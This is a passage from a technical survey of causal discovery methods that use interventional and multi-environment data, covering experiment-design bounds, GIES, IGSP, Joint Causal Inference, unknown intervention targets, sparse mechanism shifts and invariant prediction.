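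Randomising many variables at once sharply reduces the number of experiments needed. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) consider what an experiment reveals about a pair of variables. If it randomises exactly one of them, it tests for an effect in one direction. If it randomises neither, it tests whether they are adjacent. If it randomises both, it provides no information about the pair. To determine how the two variables are causally related, researchers need a test in one direction plus either an adjacency test or a test in the other direction.

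One can plan the experiments by giving each variable a different binary number and randomising, in the k-th experiment, every variable with a 1 in the k-th place. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable but not the other and tests whether the first affects the second. Eight variables can be numbered with three digits, which gives three experiments, but the variable numbered 111 is randomised in all of them. They therefore cannot show whether another variable causes it or is unrelated to it, and a fourth, purely observational experiment is necessary. With seven variables, none needs the number 111, so three experiments are enough. In general, the worst case requires log₂ N experiments, rounded down, plus one. For 1,000 variables that is 10 experiments, compared with 999 when each randomises a single variable.

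More experiments are needed if each one can randomise at most k of the N variables. When k is less than half of N, (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k experiments suffice. With 64 variables and at most eight randomised at once, this gives 19 experiments, compared with the 7 needed without a limit and the 63 needed when randomising one variable at a time.

All these results assume faithfulness, error-free independence tests, and no hidden confounders, feedback loops or selection effects. They concern the number of experiments, not samples, so they are best read as a standard for judging practical designs. Randomisation is a hard intervention, but the theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that the binary scheme also works with soft interventions if one of the experiments is purely observational.

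### Searching for the right class

The number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so algorithms can check only a small share of them. Hauser and Bühlmann's Greedy Interventional Equivalence Search (GIES) gives each class a score and moves step by step to better ones. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the usual score is

maximum log-likelihood − (k/2) log n

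where n is the sample size and k is the number of variables plus the number of arrows. When GIES estimates how a variable depends on its parents, it leaves out data from experiments that targeted that variable. It starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single addition that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it tries deletions and then reversals, and it repeats the cycle until nothing improves the score.

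Hauser and Bühlmann tested GIES on data from 4,000 random linear models. It clearly beat both a version that searched individual graphs instead of equivalence classes and an older algorithm that ignored which data came from interventions. For up to 20 variables, it did about as well as an exact search, which becomes too slow for larger systems.

An algorithm is *consistent* if its probability of finding the correct class approaches one as the sample grows. Hauser and Bühlmann (2015) proved that, under faithfulness, the probability that the best-scoring class is the correct one also approaches one, but they did not prove that GIES finds that class. Wang, Solus and colleagues (2017) showed in *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* that GIES can stop at a different class, so it is not consistent in general.

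Their counterexample has seven variables, with interventions on variables 4 and 5 and a larger observational sample. If GIES reaches a particular wrong graph, the only move that could raise the score is reversing the arrow 5 → 4. The change in score depends on the difference between two sample correlations that have the same distribution, so the reversal lowers the score half the time, however large the samples are, and GIES stops at the wrong graph. The proof does not establish how often GIES reaches that graph, but in simulations based on this example, it recovered the true graph less often than the alternative Wang and colleagues proposed.

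That alternative, Interventional Greedy Sparsest Permutation (IGSP), searches over orderings of the variables. In each ordering, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. Wrong orderings tend to produce extra arrows. If the true graph is X → Y ← Z, the ordering X, Z, Y gives the two correct arrows, while Y, X, Z gives three because X and Z are dependent given Y. IGSP therefore swaps neighbouring variables to look for an ordering with as few arrows as possible.

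Interventions help choose between orderings with equally few arrows. If an intervention on i alone changes the distribution of j, the version by Yang and colleagues does not move j ahead of i. It prioritizes reversing arrows that conflict with the experiments, such as i → j when intervening on i leaves j unchanged.

Wang and colleagues proved that their version is consistent for hard interventions, and Yang and colleagues extended the guarantee to soft ones. The extended guarantee requires observational data, faithfulness and no hidden confounders, and Tian and Pearl's influentiality condition must hold for every intervention. For interventions with more than one target, Yang and colleagues add a similar condition on conditional distributions.

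Yang and colleagues compared the algorithms on random linear models with 10 or 20 variables. They simulated three types of intervention: hard interventions, ones that weakened the parents' influence tenfold, and ones that were hard in half of the cases and had no effect in the rest. The two versions of IGSP did about equally well on hard interventions, and the newer one did better on the other two types. In ten-variable systems, the newer version also generally made fewer errors than GIES, but GIES did better with ten interventional datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the way GIES's score pools data across experiments.

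Wang and colleagues likewise found that GIES sometimes did better with smaller samples, while IGSP did better as the samples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to which algorithm will do better on a small dataset. The simulated systems were also much smaller than a cell's full gene network, and Yang and colleagues say the main obstacle to using IGSP on thousands of genes is the speed and accuracy of independence tests. Both algorithms need a correct list of targets, which biologists may not have if an intervention affects genes other than the intended one.

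## What can be learned when nobody knows which mechanisms changed?

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can cut DNA at unintended places, so a biologist who knocks out one gene may unknowingly alter several. When a cloud computing service breaks down, engineers have data from before and after the fault and want to find out which component failed. If the environments are countries or years, nobody chose which mechanisms would change.

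Most methods for such data pool the rows from all environments into one table and add a column that records each row's environment. This *environment variable*, E, becomes an extra node in the causal graph. An arrow from E to a variable means that the variable's mechanism differs between environments. A discovery algorithm then looks for the arrows from E along with all the others. Yang and colleagues added similar nodes for interventions, but they knew in advance which variables those nodes pointed to.

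### How an environment variable orients an edge

Suppose X causes Y, there are no hidden confounders, and only the mechanism of Y differs between environments. If E denotes the environment, the graph is X → Y ← E, so Y is a collider. X has the same distribution in every environment, so it is independent of E in the pooled data, but the two become dependent given Y. If Y caused X instead, the graph would be E → Y → X, and X would depend on E but be independent of it given Y. Independence tests therefore show both which mechanism changed and the direction of the edge.

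If only the mechanism of X differs, the graph is E → X → Y, and Y is independent of E given X. The two-variable example from the first section has this form. Gregory Cooper's LCD algorithm (1997) searches for this pattern. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) shows that, if faithfulness holds and X does not cause E, the pattern also rules out a hidden confounder of X and Y. If there were one, X would be a collider between E and the confounder, and conditioning on X would make E and Y dependent. The distribution of Y given X is therefore also the distribution Y would have if somebody set X by hand.

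When hidden confounders are possible, the pattern X → Y ← E still shows that Y does not cause X, but it no longer shows that X causes Y, because a hidden common cause could account for the whole association between X and Y.

If the mechanisms of X and Y both change, the environment variable E points to both. No independence remains among the three variables, so the tests can't orient the edge between X and Y. Pooling more environments makes this more common, a problem the next section discusses. A single environment variable also doesn't show in which environment a mechanism changed. In *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery and Intervention Detection over Multiple Environments*, Mian, Kamp and Vreeken look for the interventions in each environment separately, without knowing which datasets are observational.

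### Joint Causal Inference

Mooij and colleagues turned the device into a framework called Joint Causal Inference (JCI). They distinguish *system variables*, whose causal relations are of interest, from *context variables*, which describe the environment. A context variable can record an added chemical, the laboratory or the age of the patients. The researcher first lists the context variables and pools the data, then deals with any context variables that determine one another. The researcher then runs an existing discovery algorithm on the pooled data, using some background knowledge about the context variables.

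Using several context variables instead of one can make more of the graph identifiable. Mooij and colleagues use the example of violent computer games and aggression at school. Suppose that some countries ban the most violent games, which affects only how long pupils play, and that some schools run programmes that affect only aggression. A single variable for the combination of policies would point to both playing time and aggression, and would leave the direction open. With one variable for each policy, the graph might be

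ban → playing time → aggression ← school programme.

Aggression would then be independent of the ban among pupils with the same playing time and school programme. This is the LCD pattern again, and it would show that playing causes aggression and that no hidden trait, such as a genetic predisposition, confounds the two.

JCI always assumes that one structural causal model describes the context and system variables together. This model may contain cycles even if no single environment does. For example, when a car goes uphill, the engine drives the wheels, but when it goes downhill, the wheels drive the engine, so a graph that covers both situations needs arrows in both directions. JCI's other three assumptions are optional.

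One assumption is that no system variable causes a context variable. This is safe for a patient's age, or for an intervention that experimenters chose before they measured anything. It fails if a doctor chooses the treatment based on examination results that are among the system variables. Without this assumption, independence of E and Y given X no longer shows that X causes Y. Y could cause X, which causes E, or X could cause E and be associated with Y only through a hidden confounder.

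Another assumption is that context and system variables have no hidden common cause. Randomisation is the usual justification, but it rules out only common causes that existed before the random draw. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin to decide which plants get sugar dissolved in water, and gives the other plants nothing. If the data record only the sugar, it will seem to make plants grow even if only the water does. The coin flip is then a hidden common cause of sugar and growth, because it also determines which plants get water.

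Researchers who drop this assumption can no longer tell whether a context variable affects a system variable or only shares a cause with it. They lose less information about how the system variables affect each other. For example, the LCD pattern still shows that X causes Y, because the argument does not depend on why E and X are associated.

Both assumptions are plausible when the context variables are differences in DNA, because a gene's activity does not change the DNA a person was born with, and inheritance shuffles DNA variants roughly at random. In 2007 Chen and colleagues used such context variables to study how genes affect one another's activity.

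For convenience, the remaining assumption treats every pair of context variables as if they shared a hidden cause and neither affected the other, so the algorithm need not work out why certain conditions occurred together. Mooij and colleagues prove that this does not harm conclusions about the system if the other two assumptions hold and no two context variables are independent, even conditionally. Designs with one intervention at a time meet this last condition, because whenever the indicator for one intervention is 1, all the others are 0, but a balanced design that tries every combination does not meet it. Dropping the assumption takes more computing time, but Mooij and colleagues found that it made little difference to accuracy.

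### When context variables determine one another

Like other methods based on independence tests, JCI requires faithfulness, including for the context variables. Experimental designs often violate this requirement. For example, in 2005 Sachs and colleagues published measurements of proteins in human immune cells under different chemical treatments. In the version that Mooij and colleagues analyse, which has 14 conditions and 11,672 cells, a general activator was present in exactly those conditions that contained neither of two other chemicals, PMA and β2CAMP.

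Anyone who knows whether a cell received PMA or β2CAMP therefore knows whether it received the activator. Given those two context variables, the activator is constant, so it is independent of every protein, even proteins that it affects directly. An algorithm that relies on faithfulness would wrongly conclude that there are no arrows from the activator to those proteins.

Deleting the activator's column is unsafe, because the activator could then act as a hidden common cause of the remaining context variables and the proteins. Mooij and colleagues instead merge the three columns into one with three possible values. One can then no longer tell which of the three treatments affected a protein, but can still learn the relations among the proteins. Another option is to leave out the two conditions with PMA or β2CAMP, which removes 1,620 cells, or 14 per cent of the data.

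Pooling can also fail to use what is known about hard interventions. Suppose X causes Y without confounding, and an experiment randomises X but draws its values from X's original distribution. The joint distribution of X and Y stays the same, so E appears to have no effect. A method that uses the knowledge that X was randomised could still infer from the association between X and Y that X causes Y.

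### Hidden causes that are fixed within each environment

Some discovery algorithms assume no hidden confounders, while others allow any number. *Pseudo-causal sufficiency*, an assumption in between, allows hidden confounders to differ between environments but requires each to have a fixed value within an environment. Each confounder is then a function of the environment E, so conditioning on E holds it constant.

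For example, suppose that a national policy affects both playing time and aggression, and playing has no effect on aggression. The two will be associated in the pooled data, but not among pupils in the same country. An algorithm designed for data without hidden confounders can therefore still find the correct adjacencies if it includes E, here the country, in its tests. CD-NOD, a method for data whose mechanisms change over time or between environments, assumes that every hidden confounder is a function of E, as this policy is.

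A genetic predisposition would violate the assumption because it varies among pupils in the same country. Even when the assumption holds, a confounder produces arrows from E to both variables it affects, just as two separate mechanism shifts would. Independence tests cannot distinguish these explanations, and if the two variables are adjacent, E does not help orient the edge between them.

### What unknown targets cost without hidden confounders

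The equivalence classes from the previous section need not grow when the intervention targets are unknown, provided there are no hidden confounders and one dataset is known to be observational. Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) proved this for both soft and hard interventions in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*.

Squires and colleagues count a variable as a target if its conditional distribution differs from the observational one whichever other variables one conditions on, including none. A variable that is not a target never meets this criterion, because its distribution given its parents has not changed. A true target meets it unless the change happens to disappear for some conditioning set. They assume this never happens, and call the assumption *direct I-faithfulness*. Methods for known targets do not need it.

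They give an example of what goes wrong without it. X causes Y, and X is normally distributed with variance 1. An intervention on Y changes how Y depends on X but leaves the variance of Y at 2.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Y given X (true graph X → Y) | mean X, variance 1 | mean 0.5X, variance 1.75 |
| Distribution of Y | mean 0, variance 2 | mean 0, variance 2 |
| X given Y (rival graph Y → X) | mean 0.5Y, variance 0.5 | mean 0.25Y, variance 0.875 |

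The rival graph, with an intervention on X, produces exactly the same data. A researcher who knew that the intervention targeted Y could reject the rival graph, because in that graph an intervention on Y alone would not change the distribution of X given Y. Without knowing the target, the researcher cannot determine the causal direction.

With 20 variables, each variable has 524,288 possible conditioning sets, so testing them all is impractical. Squires and colleagues therefore extended IGSP, the search over orderings from the previous section. Their algorithm, UT-IGSP, builds a graph for each ordering it considers and checks which variables' distributions, given their parents in that graph, have changed. It searches for orderings that need few arrows and few targets. They proved that it finds the correct class as the sample grows.

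*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Gaussian Structural Causal Models under Unknown Interventions* (Gamella, Taeb and colleagues, 2022) makes stronger assumptions and can identify more. It assumes linear equations with Gaussian noise, with the same coefficients in every environment, so that only the noise changes. Changes in the variance of the noise can help identify the graph, but shifts in its mean do not, because the noise means in any rival graph can be adjusted to match them.

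Suppose X = U and Y = X + V, where both noise terms have variance 1. In the reversed graph, the coefficient of Y in the equation for X is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the variance of U doubles and the variance of V triples, the coefficient becomes 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. The model does not allow coefficients to change, so this shift rules out the reversed graph. If both variances double, however, the coefficient stays at 0.5 and either graph fits.

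Gamella and colleagues exclude this last case by assuming that when several noise variances change between two environments, each changes by a different factor. Under faithfulness and one further technical condition, the sparsest graphs that fit the data are exactly those with the correct adjacencies, the correct colliders and the correct parents for every variable whose noise variance changed. These graphs form Tian and Pearl's class, but Gamella and colleagues allow several unknown mechanisms to change at once and don't require an observational dataset. In the example, the direction is identifiable even though both mechanisms changed, but it would not be under unrestricted soft interventions on both variables.

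The GnIES algorithm searches for the class with the best likelihood after a penalty for complexity. It estimates the coefficients from all environments together, which helps when each has few observations. Methods based on independence tests usually need larger samples.

### Hidden confounders and several sites

With hidden confounders, not knowing the targets can cost a great deal. Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, compare two explanations for a pair of datasets, one observational and one from an experiment:

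- X causes Y, a hidden confounder affects both, and the experiment changed only X.
- Y causes X, there is no confounder, and the experiment changed both X and Y.

Suppose a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and the distributions of both variables change between environments. If the researcher knows that X was the only target, the change in Y proves that X affects Y. If the targets are unknown, it is also possible that Y was the target and affects X. Without the confounder, the distribution of Y given X would stay the same if X affected Y and only X was targeted, which would reveal the direction. With the confounder, that conditional distribution changes too, so the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

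Jaber and colleagues worked out which combinations of graph and targets are indistinguishable in general. They add a node for each pair of environments, with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms differ between the two. They then reduce the enlarged graph to one over the observed variables and the added nodes, in which two nodes are adjacent if no conditioning set separates them. Two combinations are indistinguishable when their reduced graphs have the same adjacencies, the same colliders between non-adjacent nodes, and the same colliders on certain longer paths.

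Their algorithm, Ψ-FCI, starts with every pair of nodes connected. It removes the edge between two observed variables if some conditioning set makes them independent. It removes the edge between an added node and a variable if some conditional distribution of that variable is the same in both environments. It then orients colliders, directs all edges away from the added nodes and applies the rules of FCI, a standard algorithm for data with hidden confounders. Given correct test results and a suitable form of faithfulness, it finds every arrowhead and tail common to all the equivalent explanations. Mooij and colleagues proved that the output of their own adaptation of FCI is correct, but not that it includes everything that can be learned.

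An edge from an added node to a variable does not prove that the variable was a target. In the first explanation above, the experiment changed only X, but the added node is also adjacent to Y because conditioning on X opens the path through the confounder, and not conditioning on X leaves the causal path open.

The theory covers soft interventions, and *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) develops a corresponding theory for hard interventions. Gamella and colleagues note that Jaber and colleagues did not test the algorithm on data.

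Researchers sometimes have data from several sites and run experiments at some of them. Li, Jaber and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal discovery from observational and interventional data across multiple environments*, show that purely observational data from several sites are equivalent to data from one site under interventions with unknown targets. When the data include experiments, treating differences between sites and experimental interventions alike can produce false arrows in the causal graph.

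Suppose a protein X affects a protein Y, and the mechanism of X differs between a laboratory and a hospital. Both sites provide observational data, and the laboratory also runs an experiment on Y. If researchers pool the observational data, the distribution of X will differ between the pooled data and the experiment, because only the pooled data include the hospital. An algorithm given the experiment's target, Y, will attribute this difference to the experiment and wrongly infer that Y causes X.

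To avoid this, Li and colleagues use separate nodes for differences between sites and for interventions. Their algorithm, S-FCI, accepts known and unknown intervention targets at any number of sites, and its conclusions are correct if the test results are correct. They did not prove that it finds everything the data can identify. They assume that the causal graph is the same at every site, that every site provides observational data, and that interventions at different sites never produce identical mechanisms.

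### Learning the graph and the targets by gradient descent

In 2020 Brouillard and colleagues replaced the search over separate graphs with continuous optimisation. Their method, Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data (DCDI), assigns a probability to each possible arrow and, when the targets are unknown, to each possible target in each environment. Neural networks model each variable's distribution given its parents. A variable uses the same network in every environment except those where it is a target, and each of those has a separate network for it.

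Gradient descent adjusts the networks and the probabilities together to make the data as likely as possible. A constraint pushes the graph towards having no cycles, and penalties discourage extra arrows and extra targets. Without the penalty on targets, the method could give every variable a new mechanism in every environment, and a wrong graph would then fit as well as the true one.

Brouillard and colleagues proved that DCDI's best-scoring solution has the correct targets and a graph from the correct known-target class. The proof assumes no hidden confounders, unlimited data, sufficiently flexible networks and a form of faithfulness. In practice, gradient descent may stop at a worse solution. Ni stresses that better computation does not by itself strengthen identification, and DCDI identifies the same class as UT-IGSP. DCDI's contribution was to combine flexible modelling of nonlinear mechanisms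 and the search for targets in one optimisation.

Gamella and colleagues also caution that some gradient-based methods may perform well because of an artifact of simulated data. Reisach and colleagues showed in 2021 that the variance of simulated variables often increases along the causal order, so sorting variables by variance can match these methods' results.

In 2022, Faria and colleagues dropped the earlier requirement to know which samples came from the same intervention. That same year, Hägele and colleagues estimated probabilities for different graphs and intervention targets instead of choosing a single best answer. *Bayesian causal discovery from unknown general interventions* (2023) also takes this probabilistic approach, and allows an intervention to change which parents its target has.

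## How do sparse or independent changes single out the true graph?

Methods for unknown targets identify a class of graphs whose size depends on which mechanisms shifted. Two assumptions about the shifts make it likely that only the true graph remains. One is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from the first section, that only some of the mechanisms differ between two environments. The other is that mechanisms change *independently*, so knowing how one changed provides no information about the others.

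Neither assumption implies the other. If two countries differ in every mechanism and the differences are unrelated, the changes are independent but not sparse. If a loose cable in a machine with 20 parts always disturbs the same two parts, the changes are sparse but not independent.

### Counting shifts

In the binary example from the first section, a shift in P(X) changed both P(Y) and P(X | Y). Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf prove in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that this pattern extends beyond that example. Suppose X causes Y without confounding, exactly one mechanism shifts, and E denotes the environment.

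- If P(X) shifts, the graph is E → X → Y. The path from E to Y is open, so P(Y) changes. E and X are adjacent, so they remain dependent given Y, and P(X | Y) changes too.
- If P(Y | X) shifts, the graph is X → Y ← E. E and Y are adjacent, so P(Y) changes. X and E are dependent given the collider Y, so P(X | Y) changes too.

Under faithfulness, the true graph therefore always needs one change and the reversed graph two.

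For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues define the *Mechanism Shift Score*. Take a candidate graph G. For every variable and every pair of environments, check whether the variable's distribution given its parents in G differs between the two. The score is the number of differences:

MSS(G) = Σⱼ Σ₍ₑ﹤ₑ′₎ [1 if Pᵉ(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ in G) ≠ Pᵉ′(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ in G), otherwise 0]

No graph can score lower than the true one. If the true mechanism of Xⱼ differs between two environments, E has an arrow to Xⱼ, so Xⱼ depends on E whatever other variables we condition on. The distribution of Xⱼ given its parents therefore changes in every candidate graph, whichever parents that graph gives it. This means each change included in the true graph's score is also included in the score of every other graph.

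Other graphs can still tie with the true graph for the lowest score. Within the Markov equivalence class, the tied graphs are exactly those that Jaber and colleagues' criterion for unknown targets cannot distinguish when there are no hidden confounders. Perry and colleagues add a calculation of how likely it is that only one graph is left.

### How many environments are enough?

A wrong graph from the equivalence class gives at least one variable, Xⱼ, the wrong parents, either by leaving out a true parent Z or by including a true child Z. If the mechanism of Z shifts between two environments and the mechanism of Xⱼ does not, the distribution of Xⱼ given its parents in the wrong graph changes, but its distribution given its true parents does not.

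Suppose each mechanism differs between any two environments with probability ρ. Because mechanisms shift independently, a pair of environments exposes the error with probability at least ρ(1 − ρ). One can split n environments into n/2 separate pairs (rounded down if n is odd), and the chance that none of them exposes the error is at most (1 − ρ(1 − ρ)) to the power n/2. Adding up this risk over the M graphs in the equivalence class gives

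P(only the true graph has the lowest score) ≥ 1 − M · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

The full theorem also allows ρ to differ between mechanisms.

Three variables with an arrow between every pair can form six graphs, one for each causal order. None of these graphs implies any independence, so M = 6.

| Shift probability ρ | 20 environments | 40 environments | 80 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
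| 0.2 or 0.8 | no guarantee | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.14 |

With ρ = 0.95, where mechanisms almost always shift, the bound reaches 0.98 only at about 236 environments. The same is true of ρ = 0.05, where they almost never shift, so "sparse" is a slightly misleading name for what the theorem needs. A mechanism has to shift reasonably often while its neighbour stays the same, and this is most common when ρ is 0.5.

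These figures are lower bounds and are probably quite loose. Twenty environments form 190 pairs, but the proof uses only 10 of them, because pairs that share an environment are not independent.

### Why pooling can hide the direction

Suppose X causes Y, only the mechanism of X changes between environments 1 and 2, and only the mechanism of Y changes between environments 1 and 3. If we pool all three environments, the environment variable E points to both X and Y, and the edge between X and Y stays undirected, as the previous section explained. If we compare environment 1 with just one of the others, only one mechanism differs, so we can identify the direction.

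Pooling works less well as environments are added. Perry and colleagues simulated random graphs with six variables and five environments, in each of which half of the mechanisms differed from a common baseline. A given mechanism therefore stays at its baseline in all five environments with probability 1/32, but in both of any given pair with probability 1/4. The researchers first assumed perfect knowledge of which distributions had changed. As they added environments, the pairwise score recovered the whole graph, while the PC algorithm on pooled data recovered only the equivalence class. The gap was smaller when shifts were very rare or very common.

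They then used finite samples, typically 500 from each of three environments, with nonlinear mechanisms. Pooling gave fairly reliable directions because it used all the data at once, but it left more edges undirected. Pairwise comparison with a flexible, kernel-based independence test oriented more edges but made some extra errors when samples were small. A test designed for linear relations did noticeably worse. All the methods started from the correct equivalence class, so the results exclude errors a researcher would make in finding it.

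Weak tests sometimes helped. In one two-variable simulation, both mechanisms shifted, which should have made the causal direction unidentifiable. The method still found the right direction because the tests missed the shift in P(Y | X). Perry and colleagues conclude that the method can be useful when many mechanisms shift, as long as only a few shifts are large enough to detect. Relying on this seems unwise, because a test may also miss changes that would have ruled out a wrong graph.

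### Linear systems

Ghassami, Kiyavash and colleagues had already applied both ideas to linear equations in *Multi-domain Causal Structure Learning in Linear Systems* (2018). Their model for two variables has three parameters: the variance of the cause, the coefficient, and the variance of the effect's noise. To apply their *principle of minimal changes*, they count how many of these parameters differ between environments. In the following example, X causes Y, and both the variance of X and the coefficient change.

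| Graph | Parameter | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | variance of X | 1 | 2 |
| X → Y | coefficient | 1 | 3 |
| X → Y | noise variance of Y | 1 | 1 |
| Y → X | variance of Y | 2 | 19 |
| Y → X | coefficient | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Y → X | noise variance of X | 0.5 | 0.11 |

Both mechanisms have shifted, so the Mechanism Shift Score is two for each graph. Counting parameter changes still favours the true graph, which has two rather than three. Apart from exact cancellations, this works whenever one or two of the three parameters change between some pair of environments. The extra information comes from assuming linearity, so the count may mislead if the relation is curved.

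If all three parameters change every time, counting changes can't reveal the direction, but independence still can. Each environment supplies one value of each parameter, which can serve as a data point. The variance of X is unrelated to the coefficient and the noise variance of Y in the true direction, but the corresponding parameters are usually related in the reverse direction. For example, if only the variance of X varies, then the variance of Y, the reverse coefficient and the reverse noise variance all rise and fall together. Ghassami and colleagues therefore choose the direction in which the parameters depend less on each other.

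Ten environments give only ten data points, too few for a general test of independence. Ghassami and colleagues use a simpler check that compares the average of one parameter when another is highest with its average when the other is lowest. As the number of environments grows, the difference goes to zero in the true direction but not in the reverse. In simulations with 1,000 samples per environment, fewer than ten environments were generally enough, or two when some parameter stayed fixed. CD-NOD, from *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019), applies the same principle without assuming linearity.

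### The causal de Finetti theorem

*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) explains what independently varying mechanisms mean in terms of data by extending a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if reordering it does not change its probability. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was first drawn at random. Observations from one environment have the same structure. They are independent given the environment's mechanisms, but when the mechanisms are unknown, each observation provides some information about the next.

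For pairs (X, Y), Guo and colleagues add a condition: once we know the X values of some cases, the X value of a further case provides no information about their Y values. The joint distribution can then always take the form

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ describes the mechanism of X, ψ describes the mechanism of Y, and the two are statistically independent. The independence of mechanisms, which is normally assumed, therefore follows from conditional independences that researchers can test.

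Two observations per environment are enough for such a test. Suppose symptoms (X) cause diagnoses (Y), and take two patients from each of many hospitals. The first patient's symptom, X₁, provides information about which symptoms are common at that hospital, and therefore about X₂. But once we know X₂, X₁ provides no further information about the second patient's diagnosis, Y₂. If Y caused X instead, X₁ and Y₂ would be dependent given X₂ but independent given Y₁. With data from a single hospital, the two patients are independent, and neither test can distinguish the two directions.

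Guo and colleagues prove that the same approach identifies the whole graph for any number of categorical variables, provided there are no hidden confounders and a suitable form of faithfulness holds. They expect the theorem to hold for continuous variables but have not proved it. The theorem does not require sparse changes, so every mechanism may differ in every environment. Its faithfulness condition even rules out mechanisms that never vary.

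This approach needs a very large number of environments, because each one counts as a single data point in the independence tests. In simulations with two variables and two observations per environment, Guo and colleagues tried between 100 and 4,000 environments, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. They used 10,000 environments for three variables and 100,000 for four. Hardly any real study has that many, and Guo and colleagues say that a practical algorithm would need to use more observations from each environment. Reizinger and colleagues have since relaxed the conditions for identification, according to *Multi-Domain Causal Discovery in Bijective Causal Models* (2025).

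### Does the true model adapt faster?

If only a few mechanisms shift, a model with the correct causal structure should need few corrections afterwards. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed using this to find causal direction. They train two models on plenty of data from one environment. The first model factorises the distribution along A → B and the second along B → A, and both fit equally well. The models then continue training on a handful of examples from a second environment, and the one that improves faster is more likely to have the right direction.

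Suppose A causes B, each has ten possible values, and only P(A) shifts. The correct model has to relearn only the 9 free parameters of P(A), while the reversed model has to relearn all 99 in P(B) and P(A | B). In 10,000 such simulated shifts, the correct model typically adapted faster, and the gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With more data the two models fitted equally well again, so many short episodes are more useful than one long one. If P(B | A) shifts instead, the correct model has to relearn 90 parameters and the reversed one up to 99. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage would then be smaller.

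The opposite can even happen, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. They note that the standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not directly on how many do. They proved that for variables with K values, after a shift in the cause, the squared distance the parameters have to move is at least K times larger for the reversed model than for the causal one.

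A hard intervention on the effect can reverse this ranking. The causal model has a separate distribution of Y for each of the K values of X, and all K must change to the new distribution of Y, while the reversed model has only one distribution of Y to change. The reversed model's K distributions of X given Y must also change, but only to the original distribution of X, which the intervention does not change. If the new distribution of Y is extreme enough, the reversed model has to change less overall.

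Le Priol and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with K = 20. The causal model adapted faster after shifts in the cause, while the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The first gap was larger, so the causal model still adapted faster on average over an equal mix of the two. However, this result depended on how they generated the distributions. They first used Bengio and colleagues' scheme, which tends to make the distribution of the effect more uniform than that of the cause, so the direction can already be inferred from a single environment. Under a scheme without this asymmetry, the causal model had a slight advantage after shifts in the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. The large losses in the second case obscured the causal model's slight advantage in the first.

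Adaptation speed is therefore an unreliable substitute for counting changes. A hard intervention on Y changes one distribution in the true graph and two in the reversed one, regardless of how quickly each model adapts. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) skips the adaptation step and directly measures how much P(B | A) and P(A | B) change. This is faster, but it assumes that the true conditional stays the same, so it covers only shifts in the cause.

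### Are real shifts sparse?

Perry and colleagues call sparsity a hypothesis about causal systems, "not a fact", and say it is hard to verify. They suspect that it depends on the level of description. The laws of physics do not shift, whereas in a very coarse model with many unmeasured causes, every mechanism may shift. Shifts would then be sparse for well-chosen variables at a level in between.

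Recent work mostly builds on the hypothesis instead of testing it. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) favors sparse explanations because a model has a shorter description when it reuses the same mechanism in several environments. In simulations with ten environments and two, four or seven different mechanisms, the shortest description tended to include more mechanisms when the true number was higher. A preference for few mechanisms therefore need not override the data, but these simulations don't show that real systems have few mechanisms.

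*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler and colleagues, 2026) applies the hypothesis to World Values Survey answers, treating countries as environments. Its model is built to favour sparse shifts, so its sparse results are not independent evidence for the hypothesis. The paper also refines the hypothesis by ruling out shifts that barely alter a distribution. Finite samples cannot reveal such shifts, and with enough respondents almost any two countries would show slight differences in everything.

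*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that shifts are independent and that each mechanism differs between two environments with probability below 0.5. If the mechanisms of two variables shift together in many pairs of environments, the method treats this as a sign that the mechanism of a hidden variable has shifted.

Measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions give a rough idea of how sparse shifts are in real data. Even in the best-scoring graph that Perry and colleagues found, about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms shifted between two conditions on average. If every mechanism shifted at that rate, nine environments would be too few for their theorem to guarantee anything.

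## How does invariant causal prediction find the causes of one variable?

Counting shifts works poorly when nearly every mechanism changes, as in the protein data. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) needs only one mechanism to stay the same, that of a response variable, Y. The researcher chooses Y and asks which of the other observed variables, the *predictors*, are its parents. The predictors' mechanisms may all change, and the researcher doesn't need to know which ones did. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proposed finding the parents by looking for sets of predictors whose relation to Y is the same in every environment.

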